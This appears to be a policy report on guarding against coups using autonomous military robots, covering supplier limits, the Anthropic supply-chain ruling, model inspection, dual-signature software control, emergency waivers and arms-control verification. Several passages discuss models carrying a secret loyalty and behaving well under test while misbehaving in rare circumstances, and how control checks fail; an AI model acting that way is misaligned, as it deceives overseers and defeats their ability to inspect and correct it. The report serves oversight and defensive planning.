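A supplier could make its limits much stronger by training the model to refuse. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority saw a danger in this too, concluding that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The concern is also valid for other suppliers, because any company able to train a model to refuse a president's orders could use the same training to make the model follow its own.

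If the company's leaders are the plotters, the Pentagon's principle stops them from openly withholding their software but does not protect against a secret loyalty. A plotting executive would sign "all lawful uses" without complaint, because he would want his software in as many weapons as possible. The minister should therefore not treat a supplier's ready agreement as a sign of good faith. She also has a reason not to punish suppliers that state their limits openly. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies will avoid building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

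Supplier limits also fail if the supplier's own executive is treacherous. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in approving operations. But an unelected executive who can grant exceptions in effect holds a fourth key. He could grant an exception to help a president he supports carry out a coup, or refuse one to a lawful government trying to defend itself.

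The minister can avoid both problems by letting neither the company nor the ministry set the limits. Her contract would copy the legislature's short list of things armed machines may never do at home, and neither party could waive it. A supplier with further objections would have to state them before signing. If it later wanted to withdraw, it would have to keep existing machines running until another company took over, much as Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to a different vendor. As long as the law behind them holds, these terms make it harder for a president to reinterpret the contract quietly and for an executive to withdraw service in a crisis. They may also add months of negotiation and drive away bidders who want more control, which would raise the price.

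### What inspectors can find before use

A contract can't show whether a model has a secret loyalty, so someone has to check the model itself. According to the California order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military may use it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

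The government's lawyers doubted that such tests were enough. They told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like hardware, Texas Public Radio reports. Lin replied in effect that the Pentagon had never explained why its tests would miss a hidden bias, and that it had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. Two of the appeals judges agreed with the lawyers. Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the lawyers are right, excluding Anthropic doesn't remove the doubt, because it applies equally to the companies that replaced it.

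Tests can show that ordinary failures are rare. If inspectors give a machine 10,000 varied orders and it never misbehaves, the statistical rule of three that the minister used for coups suggests a failure rate below 0.03% on orders like those. She learns much less about deliberate deception. Someone who builds in a secret loyalty will try to make the machine behave well whenever it might be under test and misbehave only in rare circumstances. Inspectors can't test circumstances they haven't thought of, and they can't yet read a large model's intentions from its internal workings with any confidence. A clean test should lower her estimate of the danger, but not to near zero.

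Inspectors can make up for some of this by examining people and records as well as the finished model. They can check who had access to the training data, whether anyone altered it without a second person's approval, and whether the company can reproduce the model from its records. A plotter then has to deceive or recruit colleagues, which restores some of the difficulty that automation removes. Having several suppliers also helps, because inspectors can give the same orders to three companies' machines and investigate any that responds differently. The comparison fails if all three companies started from the same model or bought the same data.

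The testers' independence matters as much as their technique. A supplier has money at stake, the general staff want their machines on time, and a president may want a particular flaw to stay. The minister could set up two teams, one answering to her and one to the legislature, and require both to approve the machines. The second team could also check whether the machines put the head of state above the law, which would help prevent a power grab that exploits a badly designed command structure and needs no secret loyalty.

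Using two teams requires more staff with security clearances, and the machines have to work with both teams' test equipment. The biggest drawback is delay. If inspection delays the first brigades by four months, the army loses about 3% of ten years' military benefit, assuming that the rival's lead does not compound. Under the minister's rule for judging safeguards, with a break-even ratio of 0.5, an inspection that removed only a tenth of the added domestic risk would be worth the wait unless she thought defeat at least one and a half times as bad as a seizure of power. The army loses more if every later version has to wait as long, because it would then always run software four months old.

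Washington is under pressure to buy much faster than that. The Pentagon is rushing to buy new technology and has already spent tens of billions of dollars on it, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Ayoub warns that without oversight and safeguards, military AI could endanger civil liberties and lives. Hegseth's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release leaves little time for the checks described here. His Barrier Removal Board could also waive an inspection required only by the department's own rules.

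### Who can change the system afterwards

Inspecting software does little good if somebody can replace it the following week. Michael's memo rested on the fear that Anthropic could alter Claude in the middle of a war. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic hands over a finished model that doesn't change by itself, and that it can't then reach, alter or shut down that model. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to delivered models. The D.C. Circuit still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory offer updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

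The minister should want the arrangement that Lin described, in which a supplier can't access a machine once it is in service. This prevents a company executive from changing the machine later, and it gives hackers one less way in. It also matters if her supplier is foreign, as it may well be for a mid-sized democracy. Hegseth threatened to compel an American company to supply its product on his terms, and another government could press the minister's supplier to weaken or withdraw the product she relies on.

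But shutting out the company leaves all the power with whoever installs the software. If that is a single office in her ministry, its director could load an uninspected version or rewrite the standing instructions that determine whose orders the machines follow. A president could get the same result by appointing the director. She should let the army prepare and sign each new version, but require a second digital signature from the legislature's inspectors. The machines should reject any version or set of instructions that lacks either signature. Inspectors could also visit brigades without warning and compare the software on a few machines with the copy they approved.

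This would delay urgent repairs. If an enemy finds a way to jam or deceive the machines, soldiers at the front can't wait four months for a fix. She could let either signatory restore the last approved version within minutes, while still requiring both to approve a new one. That would not always be enough, because the older version may bring back an old weakness. For border units in wartime, she might accept a shorter inspection of a few days, provided those units could not enter the capital until the inspectors had finished the full one.

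This arrangement is most likely to fail through emergency exceptions. If the army labels one update in twenty as urgent in the first year and half of them in the third, inspectors are by then checking only half of the updates. Updates can also escape inspection if supplier engineers still have working passwords for machines in service, or if one official uses the other's signature to save time. The minister can have auditors count these cases every quarter and report them to the legislature, so that it learns of the shortcuts before a plotter can use them.

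## Setting legal limits that hold in a crisis

The second signature and the independent inspections protect the minister's country only if nobody can set them aside. The pressure to set them aside will be greatest when the rival moves troops, which is also when a president who plans to stay in office has his best excuse. The minister therefore needs to know who can waive each rule in an emergency and who can repeal it. The United States is a useful example because many of its rules are public and its courts have recently had to enforce some of them.

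### The American rules and who can waive them

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Designers must ensure that the people in charge of a weapon keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, so a robot unit designed for a border would probably need fresh approval before it patrolled a capital.

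The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if one of the reviewing officials cites "urgent military need". The directive sets no end date for a waiver and doesn't require anyone to tell Congress. It also exempts unarmed machines, even though they could be used to block the entrance to a legislature. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA. Its security rules are meant to stop "unauthorized parties" from interfering with a weapon, so they would not stop a president who gives an order through the normal channels. The directive is department policy, so the defense secretary can rewrite or cancel it without a vote, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive its requirements.

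On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its targeting doctrine in April, and that the new version describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

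The memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the news agency AP. Such systems would help against a rebellious colonel or a company executive, but not against a president, who is at the top of the chain. The memorandum's limits on censorship and unlawful surveillance could hamper a president who wanted to spy on his opponents, but he could easily revoke it.

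The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. An officer who used Army robots for police work would presumably break this law just as if he had used soldiers. But prosecutors who answer to the president decide whether to bring charges, and the president can pardon anyone they convict. The Act also does not cover the National Guard, the states' part-time military force, when it serves under a governor.

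The Insurrection Act is the largest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets a president send in troops when he considers that unlawful resistance has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the people involved to disperse, but he needs no vote in Congress, and the Act sets no time limit. The Supreme Court held in 1827 that a similar decision, about calling out the militia, belonged to the president alone. Congress widened the Insurrection Act in 2006 and required a president who used the new powers to report every 14 days. It repealed both changes in 2008, after governors objected to the wider powers. Only Congress can repeal either Act, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

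### The defence bill for 2027

Congress may soon turn part of Directive 3000.09 into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law on defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the directive's review process into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, which would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

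Hegseth's board would have no power over a review required by statute, and no secretary could cancel it alone. Congress would lose much of that benefit if it also copied the "urgent military need" waiver into the law. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in several rival Democratic bills.

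None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and will take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending. Lawmakers faced a government shutdown on 11 December if they could not agree on funding.

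### When the president, Congress and the courts disagree

Directive 3000.09, the Posse Comitatus Act and the Insurrection Act contain no rule for a machine that receives one order from a president and a conflicting order from a court or Congress. No such rule appears in AP's account of the June memorandum or the Arms Control Association's account of the Senate draft. The draft lists rules that autonomous weapons must obey, including international law, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy, but the list as quoted omits the Constitution and the orders of American courts.

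The gap exists because lawmakers and officials wrote these rules for other problems. The directive is there to stop weapons from killing people no commander meant to kill. A president who orders 300 approved robots to surround the Capitol has exercised human judgement over the use of force, and so has the operator who passes the order on. The two older Acts address people, who can read a court's ruling and decide whether to obey it. Soldiers in doubt can ask a lawyer or wait. A machine will do whatever its designers chose for that situation, and if they chose nothing, it will probably keep following the last valid order, which is likely to be the president's.

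The minister can ask her legislature to pass a law in advance that makes the machines protect the legislature and follow its vote by default. The law would have to name the document that settles a dispute, such as a vote certified by the speaker, and the official who sends it to the machines. It would also have to provide deputies for the speaker and that official, because a plotter would try to detain both on the first night.

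### How fast the courts acted

In 2025 President Trump sent troops, mostly National Guard, to several American cities over the objections of local leaders. The lawsuits that followed are the best recent evidence of what courts can do.

| City | Troops ordered in | First ruling against the deployment | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 7 June | 12 June | 5 | An appeals court suspended the ruling the same night |
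| Washington, D.C. | 11 August | 20 November | 101 | An appeals court suspended the ruling in December |
| Portland | 28 September | 4 October | 6 | The government sent Guard troops from California, and the judge barred those too the next day |
| Chicago | 4 October | 9 October | 5 | The Supreme Court declined to lift the ban on 23 December |

Judges took about five days to rule when a state sued at once. Washington's case took longer, partly because the city didn't sue until September. Rulings on deeper legal questions took months. In Los Angeles, Judge Charles Breyer did not rule that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act until 2 September, 87 days after it began. By then, only about 300 of more than 4,000 troops remained. Even five days would have been far too slow to stop the attempt in Seoul.

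Courts did better against deployments that lasted for weeks. After the Supreme Court's decision, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The judges had no force of their own to compel him, so they relied on officials and officers who accepted that a court order bound them. If machines did the troops' work, a judge would still need someone willing to pass the order on and able to stop the machines.

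Two episodes show how a president's officials can get around a rule without openly defying it. In Portland, after a judge barred them from using Oregon troops, they sent troops from California within a day. A law that barred only particular units would not have stopped them. In Los Angeles, soldiers' training materials listed police tasks as forbidden under the Posse Comitatus Act, but Judge Charles Breyer found that their superiors had told them a "constitutional exception" allowed some of those tasks, including crowd control. Some soldiers might have questioned that advice, but a machine would apply the exception without question once officials added it to the machine's standing instructions.

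The Supreme Court's ruling was also narrow. It covered the law Trump had used to call up the Guard, but not the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said the decision could lead a president to use regular troops more. In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis, and the Pentagon told about 1,500 soldiers to be ready. The minister should expect a president who loses in court on one legal basis to try another, so her limits should apply whichever he uses.

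### Rules for an emergency

A law without any emergency exception would be dangerous, because defending against a real attack could depend on software that inspectors haven't finished checking. The minister therefore has to allow waivers but limit their scope. Waivers could cover inspections and caps on numbers at the border, but should never cover the list of forbidden acts or the three keys for the capital.

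Every waiver should expire after a short time, perhaps 14 days, unless the legislature votes to renew it. An American president would then need a majority in both chambers to keep the power the waiver gives him. If he could instead keep it until Congress passed a law to end it, he could veto that law and would need only 34 of 100 senators to sustain the veto.

The war with Iran shows how hard it is for Congress to stop a president by vote. Since the war began in February 2026, Senate Democrats have forced more than a dozen votes to restrain Trump, and most have failed, the latest by 48 to 51, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. When a measure passed in the summer, the White House disputed its validity.

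An expiry date does little to limit an emergency power if the president can renew the power himself. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it for more than four decades. An expiry date also fails if the president controls the legislature. The Enabling Act that let Hitler rule by decree from March 1933 had a four-year limit, but a Reichstag with no opposition members renewed it in 1937 and 1939.

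The machines can enforce a waiver's expiry date automatically if the waiver is a digital permission that stops working on that date. When it expires, they should go back to the last fully inspected software and keep defending the country under their normal commanders, because it could be disastrous if units at the border shut down in the middle of a battle.

The minister should also have to notify the legislature within 24 hours, in secret if necessary. She would sign the notice, which would name the rule, the units, the threat and the end date. Opposition members need to see it, because the government's own party may prefer not to ask questions. The United States already requires a similar signature for some refusals. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered officials who reject a request to use counter-drone weapons to sign an explanation, and told them to issue time-limited approvals where tests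 show a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The minister could likewise require officials who waive a safeguard to sign an explanation.

A cap on how many machines one commander controls limits what that commander can do with a waiver. If exercises show that 300 robots can occupy the legislature, the law could bar any commander from controlling more than 200 within a day's journey of the capital. A plotter would then need a second commander's help. The cap at the border should be much higher, because machines fight better when thousands of them coordinate.

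The United States is moving towards more concentrated control of its military drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November set out plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent reports, as Military Times did earlier, that a new combatant command needs a statute. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander. If that is right, Congress would have to pass a cap to prevent the concentration.

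Each order and change of permission should also go immediately to a log kept by the legislature's auditors, so that someone outside the ministry can see what the machines are doing. If every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, nobody can delete an entry without leaving a trace. Units whose communications are jammed can store their entries and send them later. The Senate draft would require records of how a weapon chose its target, which are useful for investigating a mistaken strike, but auditors investigating a plot would also need to know who gave the order.

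Inspectors need the right to enter any base and count the machines, and they need secure jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. These officials investigate waste and abuse in federal departments, and the law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing them. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The minister's law should therefore require the legislature's consent before anyone removes an inspector. An American version would be harder to write, since the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can control officials who carry out the law. Its inspectors could probably report to Congress but might not be able to hold a key.

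A frightened legislature could still repeal these limits in an afternoon. The law can make that less likely by delaying any repeal for 60 days, though in many countries one parliament can't bind the next in this way without amending the constitution. A delay would also leave the country exposed for longer if the law turned out to contain a mistake that an enemy could exploit.

### A waiver on day one

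Suppose that at dawn, satellites show 2,000 of the rival's robots moving to the border. The general staff ask the minister for permission to load new jam-resistant software that inspectors have not seen, and to put 900 machines under a border command capped at 600. She signs a 14-day waiver at noon. The software is running by evening, so the legal limits have delayed the army by a few hours at most.

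On day two, the notice reaches a legislative committee that includes opposition members. On day five, inspectors finish a shortened check and find that the new version accepts orders from a headquarters that should have no access to the machines. This may be a programmer's mistake. The army removes the access two days later, and according to the log, nobody used it.

On day nine, the president asks to bring 300 of the machines to the capital because of reports of saboteurs. The waiver doesn't apply there, so he needs all three keys. The speaker agrees to 50 machines at a power station and none near the legislature. Human soldiers have to guard everything else, and if the reports are true, the city is less well protected than it might have been with all 300.

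The rival is still at the border on day 14, so the legislature renews the waiver for 30 days. The rival withdraws on day 31. The waiver lapses on day 44, the command returns to 600 machines, and inspectors visit the depots to count the rest.

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary could also have waived the senior reviews on day one. The waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements, so those would still have applied. But nobody would have had to tell Congress on day two or ask it for a renewal on day 14, and a weapon that had skipped the reviews could still have been in service a year later.

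The three keys and the forbidden acts have to stop a president from taking control of the capital on the first day, because a 14-day limit would take effect too late. The limit protects against a slower danger, in which each crisis leaves behind a few more uninspected machines under fewer commanders, until a president can use them to seize power.

### Signs of abuse

Every warning sign below can have an innocent explanation, so the minister needs to know what evidence would settle the question.

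| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The government seeks to renew a waiver after the threat has gone | The rival could return quickly | The date of the rival's last hostile move |
| Each renewal covers more units | The threat has spread | Whether the new units are nearer to the border or to the capital |
| Inspectors lose their jobs, or posts stay empty | Poor work or a tight budget | Whether their latest reports criticised the government |
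| The logs have gaps | Jamming or broken equipment | Whether nearby units have gaps at the same times |
| Notices arrive late or name no threat | Overworked staff | Whether orders to the machines went out on time |

Budget cuts to an inspecting office deserve as much attention as dismissals, because they attract less publicity. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon asked in the same year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The administration may only want to buy weapons faster, but the office would probably find fewer faults after such a cut.

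The minister could ask the legislature to hold a hearing automatically whenever two of these signs appear within three months. If legislators had to decide each time, the president's party could block the hearing.

### Whether a determined president would care

One objection to legal limits is that a president willing to close the legislature by force will not obey a statute about waivers, so the limits bind only honest governments and slow them down in a war. Two cases give this objection some support. South Korea's President Yoon sent soldiers into the National Assembly, although martial law gave him no power over it. President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general took effect even though a court found them unlawful.

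Few presidents set out to seize power whatever the obstacles, but some would try if it were easy and looked legal. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 1% chance over ten years that a president attempts to seize power with obedient machines, and that half of such attempts succeed. The risk of a successful seizure is then 0.5%. If two-thirds of the presidents who would try are opportunists, and clear limits deter half of those, the chance of an attempt falls to about 0.67%. If the limits also force those who still try to recruit more people, reducing their chance of success to 40%, the risk of a successful seizure falls to about 0.27%. If every president who would try were determined, the limits would lower that risk only to 0.4%.

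Law can also help other people resist. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree on when he has gone too far, and that a constitution can give them a common standard. Officers deciding whether to join a coup face the same problem. They could debate for weeks whether the president has misused his emergency powers. But if the law forbids armed robots in the capital without the speaker's key, and they appear there without it, everyone who sees them knows that he has broken the law and that the others know it too.

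All this works better if Congress sets the limits before the military has robot brigades. A president who has never commanded them loses little by accepting a cap, and no officers have yet built careers on commanding them. The Pentagon wants its new command running by October 2027, so Congress has less than a year to legislate. It could attach limits to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

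## Lowering the pressure from abroad

The minister signed her emergency waiver because the rival had moved 2,000 robots to the border. If the rival builds fewer robots or keeps them further away, her country is less likely to be defeated, and the main argument for skipping inspections and votes at home weakens.

If diplomacy halves the yearly chance of war, the chance of defeat over ten years in her illustrative case falls from 3% to 1.5% on the slow timetable and from 2% to 1% on the fast one. The fast timetable then prevents only half a percentage point of foreign risk but still adds half a point of domestic risk, so the break-even ratio rises from 0.5 to 1. The protection she gives up by adding safeguards also halves, from 0.1 points to 0.05.

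Less tension at the border could also give a general less reason to stay loyal, as McMahon and Slantchev warned. The minister therefore has to use the calmer years to put safeguards in place rather than stockpile obedient machines.

### A game between two states

The rival's government must also choose a timetable, and each side's choice affects the other. The table shows this as a game between two identical states. Each can rush, or wait and keep its soldiers while engineers develop safeguards. If both make the same choice, each has a 2% chance of defeat over ten years. If only one rushes, its chance falls to 1% and the other's rises to 3%. Rushing also raises a state's chance of a seizure of power at home from 0.5% to 1%. Each cell gives the expected harm to the minister's country and then to the rival, with defeat and a seizure of power each scored at 100.

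| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Minister waits** | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 2.0 |
| **Minister rushes** | 2.0, 3.5 | 3.0, 3.0 |

Whatever the rival does, the minister lowers her expected harm by half a point if she rushes. The rival can make the same calculation, so both rush and each ends up with an expected harm of 3.0, instead of the 2.5 they would have had if both had waited. Neither country is safer from the other, and each faces more danger from its own generals and president. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same fear, that a state that limits its own AI while others don't could put itself at a strategic disadvantage.

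Mutual restraint can be stable without a treaty in some versions of the game. A government that considers a seizure of power more than twice as bad as defeat will wait whatever its rival does. Restraint can also last if overtaking a waiting rival gains little. If rushing cut the chance of defeat by only 0.4 points, a state would score 2.6 by rushing and 2.5 by waiting, where lower scores are better. Each side would then wait as long as it was confident the other was waiting too.

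On the original figures, confidence isn't enough, because a state that cheats in secret has an expected harm of only 2.0. Suppose both sides agree to wait, but either may start building as soon as inspectors catch the other cheating. If inspectors catch a cheating state immediately, both sides rush and its expected harm is 3.0. If the chance of catching it is q, its expected harm is 2.0 + q, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore need a better than even chance of catching it to make cheating the worse choice.

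Inspectors also have to catch a cheat before it builds much of a lead. A cheat that keeps a quarter of its lead after being caught scores 2.75, and the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds to deter it. If it keeps half, it scores 2.5 even when inspectors always catch it, so it loses nothing by trying. False alarms can also destroy an agreement. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 5% of years, and each false report ends the agreement, it has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years even if both sides comply.

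### Whether the rival faces the same dilemma

The game assumes that automation endangers both governments at home, but the rival's leaders may expect robots to protect them from their own officers. If they think rushing would cut their chance of losing power from 1% to 0.5%, their score would be 2.5 when both sides rush and 3.0 when both wait. Lower scores are better, so they would reject an agreement to wait even if inspectors could detect every violation.

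China is a useful test because its rulers have long worried about the army's loyalty. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, under a principle dating from 1929 that the Party commands the gun. Political officers lead units jointly with commanders to keep the units loyal, according to the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the China specialist Larry Wortzel thinks this arrangement may slow decisions that AI would otherwise speed up.

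Xi Jinping has also removed most of his senior commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the commission had only two of its seven members left by August. They were Xi himself and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. It is unclear why Xi removed Zhang Youxia and Liu, though some analysts suggest they disagreed with him about the pace of modernisation. The purges therefore don't prove he feared a coup.

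Rulers who distrust their officers may also distrust autonomous weapons, and so share the minister's interest in limits. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) concludes that the PLA's overriding problem is how to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. He inferred this, since none of the Chinese texts he examined on the ethics of military AI discussed the Party.

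Lim's search of the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, supports the same conclusion. The number of articles saying that human commanders keep final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But writers defended human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim counted keywords in a newspaper that prints only what officials approve, so his figures show what the PLA is willing to say and can't establish what its officers believe.

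Chinese military writers do discuss other ways AI could be unreliable. A PLA Daily article in June 2026 warned about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. In January 2025 the same newspaper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. They asked whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves and insisted that AI stay under human control. They also warned that AI could make striking first the best defence and set off a new arms race. At least some Chinese strategists therefore recognise the trap in the minister's table.

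On the opposite reading, China's leaders want military AI because they distrust their own officers. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a Georgetown University study that examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from the past three years, argues that the leadership does not trust the PLA's chain of command and may use decision-support AI in place of weak, inexperienced officers. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Nouwens likewise suggests that leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty if corruption persists at high rank, though she lists political risk among the obstacles to such command.

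Both analyses concern software for headquarters, not robots for the streets, but a ruler could want either for the same reason. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The Party found other commanders and sent Xu to prison. A ruler who remembers his refusal might prefer robots that can't refuse orders.

Military AI might also disappoint Xi. Lim argues that officers frightened by the purges will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that software trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. This is less of a problem for machines that rely on their own cameras, so it could discourage Xi from replacing generals with software but not from replacing infantry with machines.

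Each reading may be right, but about different machines. Xi could welcome robots under his own command but fear those under a regional commander. He might accept limits on what field commanders can delegate to machines while rejecting any limit on his own guard. Other Party leaders could have a different interest, because a robot army that obeyed only the chairman would free him from depending on them too. The minister should watch where a rival sends its first robot units. If they go to the capital's guards and the police, its rulers probably value them for control at home. If political officers must approve the robots' orders, the rulers probably fear losing control of them.

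### What the talks cover

By early December 2026, three sets of talks had produced something relevant to military AI, but no binding limit on robot armies.

| Talks | Subject | Status | Use at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A political statement with no inspections | Not covered |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Risks and benefits of AI, and warnings about incidents | Dialogue launched, channel still being set up | Not covered |
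| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Which weapons to ban and which to regulate | Two more years to develop an instrument, which may not be binding | Civil war at most |

The 2024 understanding covers the most dangerous decision but almost no others. Wortzel contrasts it with Chinese military writings that favour autonomous systems at lower levels. He warns that an adversary in a crisis could misjudge which decisions people still make.

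The September agreement is only a few sentences long. It commits the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments were establishing the channel and expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other.

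The minister needs an agreement that deals directly with military systems. If a software fault sends the rival's robots across the border, a quick explanation might stop her from treating it as an invasion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 deal between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about where they deploy AI-enabled systems. Such an agreement can prevent an accidental war, but it doesn't stop either side from building more machines.

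The UN talks on autonomous weapons come closest to limiting the weapons themselves. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop" instead. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

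Even a binding agreement might not apply to a coup, because the talks are about the law of armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but left out riots and other internal disturbances, so a cordon of robots around a parliament would probably fall outside it. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. Such a ban could reduce the risk at home by leaving fewer machines for a plotter to take over, but it would not cover unarmed robots.

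At the White House in September, Xi called for keeping the development of AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But that standard, like the Pentagon's "human judgment", doesn't stop a president from sending robots against the legislature. A rule that did would have to specify which human may give the order, and governments are unlikely to let foreigners decide that.

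### What inspectors can count

Inspectors can count large machines. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and let each side inspect the other's bases. Armed ground robots also need factories, depots and training grounds. Observers at an exercise could count the robots and the people operating them.

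Software is much harder to inspect, and an update can remove a vehicle's need for a driver overnight. The rival also has good reason to keep its code secret, because the minister's engineers could search it for weaknesses. Command rules are no easier to check, since an army could show visitors a system that requires three keys and change it to require only one after they left.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal technical tools for detecting violations are not yet feasible, but they argue that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for this. Their proposals concern AI development, however, and inspecting data centres would reveal less about a robot brigade, whose software could run on chips inside the vehicles.

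The minister should therefore seek limits that the rival can't evade with a software update. A treaty could count every armed ground vehicle that can move without a crew, even when someone is driving it. Requiring a minimum number of operators for each machine would be a weaker limit, because the rival could bring in extra operators for the inspection.

The inspectors' ability to meet the game's requirements depends on how often they visit. If each visit has a 30% chance of finding a hidden production line, two visits have a 51% chance of finding it, which is just enough if both take place before the cheat gains any lead. A two-thirds chance requires four visits. These figures are too optimistic if the rival puts the line somewhere inspectors never go, because every visit would then miss it for the same reason.

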